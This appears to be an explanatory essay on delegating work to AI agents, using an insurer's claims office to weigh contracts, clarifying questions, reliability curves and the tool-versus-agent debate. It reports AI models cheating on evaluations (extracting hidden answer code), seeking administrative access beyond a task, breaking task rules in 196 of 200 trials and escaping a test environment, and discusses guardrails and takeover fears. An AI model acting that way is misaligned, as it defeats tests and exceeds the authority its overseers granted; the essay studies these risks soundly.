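Both surveys asked about preferences rather than observing what people delegate, and those preferences may change with use. They show that one division of work would not suit every task, but not that the division should change during a task. An employer could satisfy many of these preferences with fixed settings, such as letting an agent book travel but never send a message to a doctor. Changing the division mid-task is useful when something comes up that the settings don't cover.

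### Terms that can change

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework for such cases that covers delegation among AI agents and people. Before handing over a task, the delegator must decide how someone will check the result. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the delegator splits the task until each part can be checked. The researchers call this rule contract-first decomposition.

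Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle 200 storm-damage claims fairly. No program can check whether the settlements are fair. The insurer could split the work into matching each invoice to the policy, which a program can check, and judging whether the damage existed before the storm, which needs an experienced assessor. The framework lets the delegator assign parts to people because some parts need this kind of judgment. But some goals are hard to split, and correct parts can still add up to a bad result, as in Mai and colleagues' restaurant-booking example, so someone still has to judge whether the 200 settlements are fair as a whole.

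The two sides would also agree on how the delegator will follow progress. This could cover how often the agent reports and how much the delegator sees, from only whether the agent is running to its high-level plan, its reasoning or its full internal state. An insurer might accept a daily summary for invoice matching but want much more detail before any payments. If the files contain private medical information, a trusted third party could inspect them and confirm progress without passing on the data.

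After work begins, the insurer might add a requirement, a database might fail, or a more urgent job might arrive. The agent might exceed its budget, stop responding or produce a part that fails its check. The delegator could then adjust the instructions, give the part to another agent or divide the whole task again.

How far this happens automatically depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. If the agent that matches invoices stops responding, a backup can take over from the last saved state. If an agent handling payments starts sending money to the wrong accounts, the system should stop it or call a person. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest waiting periods and rising fees for repeated reassignment, to keep two barely qualified agents from passing a task back and forth indefinitely.

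The contract would bind both sides, with terms for renegotiation after unforeseen events and compensation if the delegator cancels. Compensation makes sense for a human assessor or an agent run by another company, but has no obvious purpose when the insurer delegates to its own software. The right to renegotiate is useful in either case. If the 200 claims turn out to be 600, an agent with that right can ask for more time instead of rushing.

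This negotiation and checking adds what the researchers call delegation overhead, so they expect short, predictable, low-stakes tasks to bypass the process.

Parts of the scheme already exist. Software agents have bid for tasks since the Contract Net Protocol of 1980. Among newer standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange tasks and report that they are stuck. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that A2A has no structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before work starts, and that it accepts a task as finished once an agent marks it finished. MCP has no built-in way to grant an agent only some of a tool's functions.

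In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) likewise conclude that these two protocols help systems work together but don't make delegation trustworthy. They found better evidence for agents' growing range of actions than for their ability to recover from errors or for independent verification of their results.

| Ability | What people have built or tested | What remains proposed or unproven |
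|---|---|---|
| Asking before acting | LookOut and present-day coding agents | Whether agents ask at the right moments |
| Handing cases to people | Experiments by Fügener, Hemmer and their colleagues | Letting the person return part of a case or dispute the assignment |
| Learning an unstated goal | AssistanceZero in Minecraft | Use in work where mistakes are costly |
| Reporting a blocked task | A2A | A standard way to renegotiate the task afterwards |
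| Reassigning work midway | Electric Elves, for a few office decisions | The full cycle of monitoring, diagnosis and reassignment across many agents |
| Contracts that bind both sides | Some components, such as signed spending limits | The complete contract, including renegotiation and compensation |

Tomašev and colleagues describe their additions to the protocols as illustrations and do not test the framework. A developer who adopted all of it would have more parts to secure and maintain, and the researchers list many ways a malicious agent or user could exploit such a market.

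### Do questions use up the attention they are meant to save?

Two-directional delegation saves time when a question prevents more work than it creates, even though answering questions takes time away from reviews, as in the claims office. Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to review a change and has to reject it if the agent misunderstood the request. If the agent can clear up a misunderstanding by asking a one-minute question first, asking saves time on average when the chance of a misunderstanding is above 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, it saves an average of two minutes per task. The saving is larger if a rejected change also takes time to explain and review again.

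One answer can also settle many cases. In the office with the broken scanner, an agent that asked whether any invoices had arrived on paper could avoid a batch of wrong refusals. If a question costs 0.5 but its answer applies equally to 50 claims, the cost per claim is 0.01. With the values from the LookOut example, asking is worthwhile at that cost for any probability between 0.01 and 0.9975. Questions about a rule or a shared fact are therefore a much better use of the officer's time than separate questions about each file.

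The objection is strongest for routine cases where the system can't reuse an answer in later cases, because every question takes the user's attention and adds to approval fatigue.

Careless answers can reduce the value of asking as much as a larger utility penalty for each question. In the LookOut example, suppose asking still lowers utility by only 0.1, but the user gives the wrong answer one time in five. Asking is then worthwhile only when p is between about 0.56 and 0.91, a slightly narrower range than when answers are reliable but asking lowers utility by 0.5. A system that asks too often may therefore make its later questions less useful, because users pay less attention to them.

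Some evidence suggests that people can intervene less even when delegation runs in both directions. Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models, easier sessions or more practice could explain the fall, so it does not show that the agent's questions saved time.

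None of these studies measured the full exchange. A fair test would give the same agent to two similar groups of workers, let it ask questions in only one group, and record the total time each group spent on instructions, answers, review and rework, along with the errors that remained.

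## Why does success on narrow tasks not by itself justify broad autonomy?

A system's record on narrow tasks is evidence of how it performs those tasks under the conditions tested. Wider authority brings longer chains of steps, situations nobody described in advance, and choices nobody tested. An employer can still have good reasons to give a particular kind of work even to an imperfect system, but those reasons do not extend to every kind.

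Suppose the claims tool that gets 99 of every 100 windscreen calculations right also reads invoices, drafts letters and schedules payments about as well. The insurer now wants the same system to run each claim from the first phone call to the final payment. The argument "it does each task well, so we can trust it with the whole job" relies on five premises:

1. The test scores show how well the system does each task.
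2. A system that does each step well will usually finish the whole job.
3. The instructions cover the situations that will come up.
4. Someone will notice serious mistakes in time to undo them.
5. The system's judgement and aims are good enough for decisions that nobody has tested.

### What a test score shows

Even a score of 99 out of 100 leaves doubt about a tool's true accuracy, because a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time would score at least that well in about 4 per cent of tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one step in 1,000, a tester needs to see about 3,000 steps in a row without a failure. Few insurers have that many test cases for an unusual kind of claim.

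A score can also be too high because the system cheated on the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it believes the prompts can affect the rate.

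### How small errors add up

If a job has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and any single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is p<sup>n</sup>.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Errors compound only when steps depend on one another. A tool that does 100 separate windscreen calculations with 99 per cent accuracy gets about one wrong, and the other 99 customers are unaffected. An agent that must get 100 linked steps right to settle one claim, with the same accuracy per step, fails on about 63 per cent of claims.

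Errors are rarely independent in practice, so the average success rate per step is a poor guide to how often an agent will complete the whole job correctly. If an insurer's agent gets 99 per cent of steps right on claims of 100 steps each, its errors could all fall in 1 per cent of the claims, leaving the other 99 per cent without a mistake, or there could be one in every claim, leaving none correct. The insurer has to test whole claims to tell these cases apart.

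The simple model also leaves out recovery from errors. If the agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do damage, the share of steps that leave a lasting error falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as cutting the error rate by nine-tenths.

An agent can repair an error only if it finds where the error began. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. Restoring a state saved before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping was at fault, so the agent would have made the same error again after going back. Agents that did detect a problem often changed their next action but not the false assumption that had caused the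 problem, and soon got stuck in the same way. The sample excludes runs in which agents recovered and succeeded, so it shows why recovery fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### How long an agent can work reliably

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

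Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human working time. Success would then decline like the radioactivity of a decaying material, and the 50 per cent horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a one-in-four chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The ratio between the two horizons would be

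T<sub>80</sub> / T<sub>50</sub> = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the tasks AI models could complete 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete 50 per cent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes. A constant failure rate over the length of a task would make the difference only about threefold, so the agents were less reliable on shorter tasks than such a rate would suggest.

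In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. A better fit came from the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)<sup>κ</sup>)

Here s sets the scale, and κ describes how the failure rate changes with length. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both models to a hypothetical agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours.

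| Success rate the employer needs | Longest task at a constant failure rate | Longest task with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

An insurer that needs 99 per cent reliability could therefore trust this agent alone only with tasks up to a limit of between one and 15 minutes, although its headline figure is two working days. Even that range is uncertain. METR uses a log-logistic curve, which fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord regards horizons at this level as deeply uncertain, and Kwa and colleagues say they had too little data to measure success rates as high as 95 per cent with confidence.

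METR's figures from 2026 don't settle the matter. In January, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most fell within the earlier margins of error. Ord notes with some puzzlement that one recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a very long 50 per cent horizon but only an average one at 80 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate depended too much on how cheating was treated for a single figure to mean much. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR cares about most were also getting harder to measure.

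### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve cannot establish whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays level or rises within each task, because all three patterns can produce the same curve. The curve is therefore not grounds for giving an agent more freedom in the fourth hour after it has worked well for three, though a falling failure rate might be.

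The failure rate can fall as runs continue because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an insurer's tasks are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. In the first hour, 30 per cent of runs fail. Of the runs that survive, 24 per cent fail in the second hour, and 19 per cent of those still going fail in the third. The rate falls because easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving runs, even though no agent has become safer while working on a given task.

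Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data gives some evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models in an earlier set of tasks. For the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and human working time may be an imprecise measure of difficulty. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to find out.

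Testing an agent repeatedly on the same task already helps in deciding what to delegate. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 per cent of cases, a model's attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. An agent's overall success rate therefore averages over some tasks it can do almost every time and others it can hardly do at all. An insurer that tests an agent several times on each kind of claim could delegate the kinds it handles reliably with more confidence than the average score would justify.

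### Instructions leave gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's instructions or reward to a contract between people. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every circumstance. Most contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee every circumstance, and writing rules for all those they can foresee would cost too much. Courts also can't verify some conditions.

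A claim file with 20 yes-or-no facts has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible combinations. A manager who spent one minute writing an instruction for each combination would need more than 2,000 working days. Most combinations don't need their own instruction, but the manager can't be sure in advance which ones do.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Nobody has mentioned the vase in its path, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round it. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but law, custom and common sense supply the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need a way to fill gaps from the same sources.

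Stronger incentives can make the gaps worse. If the insurer rewards an agent for closing claims and can't measure how fairly it treats customers, the agent may close claims by denying them. Economists have found that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be better to reward the measurable part less.

Present-day language models weaken this argument somewhat, because they have learned many customs from human writing and most would know to avoid the vase. They are less likely to know an unwritten custom, such as an office's habit of phoning bereaved customers before sending a letter. Success on windscreen calculations is little evidence of how an agent will fill such gaps, because the price, the excess and the policy limit already determine the answer.

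### Which mistakes can people catch and undo?

A gap in the instructions matters less if someone notices the resulting mistake and can put it right. Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, and v the share of those errors that someone catches while they are still reversible. If undoing an error costs c, and an error that stands does harm H, then

expected loss per decision = e·[v·c + (1 − v)·H]

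Suppose the system gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong, and an error costs £1,000 if uncorrected and £5 if corrected. If automatic checks catch 95 per cent of errors in time, the expected loss is about 55p per decision. If nothing catches them, it is £10. If the claims officer's six-minute review costs the insurer £3, and she would get every decision right, her review is worth paying for only in the second case, even though the system is equally accurate in both.

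| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Sorting invoices: let the system act and correct errors afterwards | Paying a fixed sum from a schedule: check automatically before the money leaves |
| **Hard to check** | Estimating the final cost of an injury claim: let the system act, and have a person examine a sample | Accusing a customer of fraud: have a person decide |

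A task's category can change. Better tests or successful methods of scalable oversight would make more work easy to check, and a 24-hour delay on payments would make errors easier to undo. An insurer can often safely give an agent more authority by changing the process, without changing the model.

Software actions can be harder to undo than they seem. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't reverse what it has already done outside its own system. They cite research in which restored agents could send the same payment twice. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising a repeated request, but an agent writes a new request each time, so the second may not match the first.

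### Trust for one kind of problem, or for any

People often delegate to others who don't fully share their aims. A financial adviser charges fees the client would rather not pay, but may still leave the client better off. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues worked out when such delegation is rational for someone unsure of an agent's beliefs and values.

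They first consider universal delegation, in which a person would let the agent make any decision whatever. Let u be the value she places on each result, and E<sub>π</sub> an average weighted by her own beliefs. If B(A) is the option that the agent would choose from a set A, universal delegation is rational when

E<sub>π</sub>[u(B(A))] ≥ E<sub>π</sub>[u(a)] for every set A and every option a in it

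If the agent shares her values, this condition is equivalent to what philosophers call total trust:

E<sub>π</sub>[X | the agent's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t for every quantity X and every threshold t

So if she learns only that the agent expects a claim to cost at least £5,000, she must expect the same, and likewise for every other quantity that might affect a decision.

If the agent may have different values, V, the condition covers preferences as well. Suppose she learns exactly what the agent believes and values. For any two options a and b,

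if E<sub>π</sub>[u(a) | what she has learned] > E<sub>π</sub>[u(b) | what she has learned], then E<sub>agent</sub>[V(a)] > E<sub>agent</sub>[V(b)]

Whenever she would then strictly prefer one option, the agent must prefer it too. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions include enough combinations of options to expose any disagreement.

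Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to illustrate how a person can trust an agent with one bet but not with every bet on the same subject. She thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. She knows that her agent is far too cautious: it puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent when rain is certain and at 40 per cent when dry weather is certain. She will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She should let the agent decide whether to buy it, because at prices between 40p and 60p the agent will buy only when rain is coming, and at other prices it will do what she would have done. But if the ticket cost 90p and were on sale only when the agent put the chance of rain at 60 per cent, the agent would refuse it, even though buying it would make her a certain profit of 10p.

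The condition for delegating one kind of problem is much weaker. The agent only has to do better on average over the problems that are likely to arise. For decisions to accept or reject a gamble, Herrmann and colleagues define a score

S = L − G

where L is the average cost of mistakes, including missed gains, and G is the average gain from gambles rightly accepted. A lower score is better, and delegation is rational when

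S(agent, on the problems the agent would face) ≤ S(person, on the problems she would face)

The two sets of problems may differ because the agent may have access to options that the person lacks. In one example, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes, and Bob can do so for five. Each of them opens a box if its average content is zero or more.

| Box | Equally likely contents | Opened? | Available to |
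|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Bob |
| 5 | Always 5 | Yes | Bob |

If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice scores 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11 and Bob scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57, so she should delegate. Bob has better boxes, though he is no wiser than Alice. She should delegate even if their interests conflict a little. Her average payoff is 0.67 alone and 1.90 through Bob, so if he kept 1 for himself every time, she would still average 0.90.

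Giving an AI system more authority can also make delegation riskier. If an insurer lets an agent release money, some claimants will try to talk it into paying. A tool that only calculates sums isn't exposed to such attempts, so its tests don't include them and don't show how well the agent would handle them.

The result applies to ideal reasoners who maximise expected value, and Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not behave this way. They suggest that people could estimate an agent's worth by delegating to it repeatedly and observing the results. That would suit windscreen claims, but errors made during this trial and error do more damage when the stakes are higher.

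### How much must people and AI systems tell each other?

An insurer might hope to be able to trust the agent more broadly by explaining to it everything the insurer cares about. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much communication that would take. In its model, N participants, both human and AI, exchange messages about M objectives. They succeed if, for each objective, their estimates come within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. D is the largest number of different situations that any task can present.

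The assumptions are generous. The participants reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and know what information each of the others started with. In the basic version, every message also arrives without errors. They don't need to begin with the same beliefs. Even so, a later version of the paper proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

M·N<sup>2</sup>·log(1/ε) bits

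Going from 2 objectives to 100 multiplies this minimum by 50, while requiring agreement within 0.001 instead of 0.1 only triples it. A broad job therefore has a high minimum mainly because it involves many things that people care about, and much less because they want precision.

Nayebi also gives a procedure guaranteed to work with about M·N<sup>2</sup>·D + M<sup>3</sup>N<sup>7</sup>/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>) messages. It is impractical for broad jobs because D, the number of situations, becomes too large. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce about a million situations, and forty produce about a trillion. Participants with limited computing power and noisy messages may need exponentially more messages.

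These are worst cases, and real tasks may be far easier. Much depends on the participants' starting beliefs. Nayebi cites a proof by Scott Aaronson that two participants who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε<sup>2</sup>) messages to agree on one quantity, however many situations there are. A language model trained on human writing may start with beliefs much closer to its users' than the worst case assumes, though nobody has shown that they are close enough. For windscreen claims, which involve few objectives and few relevant facts, the bounds are hardly an obstacle.

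### When a good safety record misleads

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) warn that using narrow tools without an accident can mislead a company about how well its safety methods work. A method may succeed only because the system has few possible actions, or because people are better than the system at foreseeing what it might do. These conditions may not hold for a more powerful system with wider authority.

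The claims office could make this mistake on a small scale. Suppose it has never lost money to its calculation tool because an officer approves every payment. That record is evidence about the tool and the officer together. If the office cites the record as a reason to stop requiring her approval, perhaps because a competitor has already dropped its own approval step, it removes one of the causes of the record.

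Critch and Krueger are concerned with systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, and they support their warning with argument rather than measurement. Precedents still have some value, but a trial in which the agent already had the wider authority, over claims small enough for the insurer to absorb any losses, would be much better evidence.

### General abilities and exceeded limits

The best evidence for the opposing view is that general-purpose models have taken on new kinds of tasks without new human feedback for each one. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI's model could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although its human feedback very rarely covered either. An insurer therefore doesn't need to train a new assistant for every kind of letter.

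Later progress has also been broad. In the curves Ord discusses, newer models improved mainly by failing less at tasks of every length. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models can complete has doubled about every four months. These results are evidence against any fixed boundary between what narrow assistants and general agents can do.

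The same November update gives reasons for caution. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on realistic work can be much lower than on standard tests. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, describes a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran in 11 professional fields with a limit of eight hours per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters lowered some of the scores, so those scores partly reflect refusals.

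A more capable agent may not stay within its authority. Anthropic found that Claude tried to use full administrative control just to read billing information. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, in findings that OpenAI reviewed and approved before publication. Tamindir reports that in SemiAnalysis's tests of whether agents respect limits, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

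That rate comes from a test environment, so it doesn't measure how often a claims agent would exceed its authority in ordinary work. The insurer would have to measure that separately from how many claims the agent completes, because an agent can complete a claim by breaking a rule.

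## Should some AI systems be kept as tools?

There is a good case for keeping AI as a tool when decisions are rare, hard to check and hard to undo, because waiting for a person does little harm compared with a serious mistake. The case is weaker for fast or routine work, where companies that wait can lose business to competitors that don't. The debate began with fears about AI far more capable than people, but it also applies to whether an insurer should let its software release money without a person's approval.

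### Showing an answer without acting on it

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a charity that hoped to give a future superhuman AI goals that matched human wishes. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 leading experts had checked the design, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first and he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback.

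He proposed building "tool AI" instead, on the model of Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent and a tool both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool explains it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

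A tool in this sense is not allowed to act on its own recommendations or gather data freely, though it can explain why more data would help. These limits are meant to keep a mistake in the goal from leading directly to action. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from a program that only reports its calculations.

However, such a tool is easy to turn into an agent. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, described a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next action and carries out each answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, but he expected people to connect the tool to such a program only once they were very confident it was safe. He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't drive anyone's car, and said no reasonable person would be tempted to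 connect it to the steering.

That expectation now looks wrong. A coding agent is largely a language model inside a loop of this kind, and many people have run Claude Code with its permission checks turned off. They could easily have kept a tool and chose not to, although they were risking their own files rather than a global catastrophe.

Karnofsky told Tallinn that a sufficiently powerful tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. Having a person decide whether to act on the tool's advice offers no protection if that person is malicious.

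### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a future in which very advanced AI is a large collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and some services develop new ones. Agents can be among the products, but no single agent has to run everything or rewrite itself for the technology to improve. This should remove the danger of one system with a broad goal, wide powers and a free choice of means.

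Drexler's best example is medical research. He argues that in practice people would split cancer research among different systems that model cells, design experiments and compare proposals. Other writers had imagined telling a single superintelligent system to cure cancer and finding that it stole resources or kidnapped people for its experiments. In Drexler's version, people would still oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, partly because the law already requires it. AI could help them by describing each proposal's likely effects on people and by criticising other systems' plans.

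This resembles how firms already organise work, and the systems involved can still have broad knowledge. For example, a translation service can draw on extensive knowledge of the world while being used only to translate.

The division protects people only while someone maintains it. An insurer could connect a service that assesses claims to one that writes letters and one that sends payments, and create an agent that nobody had designed as a whole. Drexler accepts that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

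### A system that only explains

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose removing agency from the AI itself instead of relying on how people use it. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ability to act on the world. They think a system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals of its own, and would only answer questions.

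The system would have two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. The inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer Y to a question X is true. It would keep no memory of earlier questions that it could use to pursue a plan. Because each question has only one correct probability under the world model, a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

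The Scientist AI's design is meant to prevent deception, self-preservation and attempts by an AI to seize control of its reward. Bengio and colleagues trace these dangers partly to training models to imitate or please people. If the training data contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", a model trained to imitate people learns that people write such things. The Scientist AI should treat the sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true.

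Even an honest forecast can change what it predicts, for example by discouraging voters before an election. The researchers would therefore ask the system for some predictions of what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect events. These predictions may be less accurate about what actually happens, because people do read them, but the system has no way to make them correct by influencing events.

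A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an agent. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. If a wrong payment costs £1,000 and the claims officer's review costs £3, as before, a payment is worth sending to her when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.3 per cent. She would then review only the doubtful cases. But if the system estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent when it was really 2 per cent, the wrong payments would go through without her review.

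The proposal is a research plan, so there are no results to show that it works. A real system would only approximate the correct probabilities, though the researchers expect more computing power to bring it closer. Their short-term version would adapt an existing language model and may keep some of the faults they want to avoid. They also acknowledge a new form of Tallinn's problem, in which a user could keep asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do and then do it. A second copy could screen such questions, but they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

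### Danger inside the calculation

A tool that never carries out its plans may still produce dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in his book *Superintelligence*, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern discusses it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A capable system has to search through many possible plans to answer a hard question, and a powerful enough search will find harmful ones that no person would have considered. The system might even take harmful steps to finish its calculation. Tallinn similarly asked what would stop a system from taking over more computers to answer a very hard question.

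Karnofsky replied that prediction is only calculation. People can imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and a program can do the same with fixed data on fixed hardware. This is a good answer for a system that has no access to other machines. Tallinn was not satisfied, because Karnofsky's design put all the difficult work into a single prediction function, and calling that function safe did not explain how to make it safe.

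The reply also does not protect the person who reads the plan. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may omit the one drawback people would have cared about. The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent. If an insurer asked a tool for the cheapest way to clear a backlog of claims, letting the software pay them would be an obvious suggestion, and perhaps a sound one.

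Drexler's answer depends on what developers reward. If they reward a system for the results that follow its advice, it may learn to give advice that people will accept. They could instead train it to predict what would happen if someone chose each option, and have it list several options with their drawbacks and risks, so that it gets no reward for persuading people. He concedes that competition could still favour systems with appealing messages, and training on human approval ratings already pushes in that direction.

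A tool that only gives advice can still have large effects if many people follow that advice. Gwern points out that millions of drivers follow directions from tools like Google Maps, and that this changes the traffic. If each driver takes the route that looks fastest, they can all end up slower.

### Why people may choose agents anyway

Gwern mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. Customers would rather be taken to their destination than given directions, and they want profits more than good advice about shares. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, faster software can at most double the speed, by the same law that limits the claims officer. The gain from removing the person grows as AI improves.

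"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the human role in a human-AI system can shrink. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the people mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

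Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so players could see when human choices had begun to hurt results. It is harder for an insurer to tell whether its officer makes its decisions fairer. She may keep improving them for years after human players have stopped being useful in chess, or she may already be making them worse without anyone noticing.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools, because an agent can choose experiments that address what it doesn't know, while a tool learns only from the data it receives. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and reached the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that were missing from the human games.

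This is a strong argument for letting systems act during training, but a weaker one for letting them act afterwards. AlphaGo did its exploring inside a game, and the finished program could just display its preferred move. The argument is stronger where no good simulation exists. A system that negotiates settlements might learn much faster by trying offers on real claimants, but an insurer should hesitate to allow this because the experiments would affect real people.

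Gwern adds that an agent can in principle always match a tool, since it can choose to only give answers. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and denies that developers can reliably make tools at all. It argues that training models to be effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is a good reason not to assume that a model will stay passive just because its developer calls it a tool. But o1 could break out only because it had access to a computer system, and developers can withhold access even when they can't fully control what a model has learned.

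Tallinn's version of the competitive argument was that groups with rival AI systems would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to reduce the time each system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure, but thought the greater danger was one reckless group developing advanced AI first. In 2012 he added that people willing to release an unsafe agent for the sake of power would not use anyone's safety theory, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

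Drexler gives the best answer by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and high-speed trading leave no time for a person to decide, so he expects AI to control them. Strategy changes slowly enough for people to decide, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options to them. For example, the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy includes very fast responses.

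If software can place a trade in about a thousandth of a second and a person needs about two seconds to approve it, approval takes roughly 2,000 times as long as the trade. But a board that spends a week approving a three-year strategy uses less than 1 per cent of that period. A competitor that let AI choose its strategy would therefore gain almost nothing from the speed, though it could gain a great deal if the AI chose better than the board from the same options.

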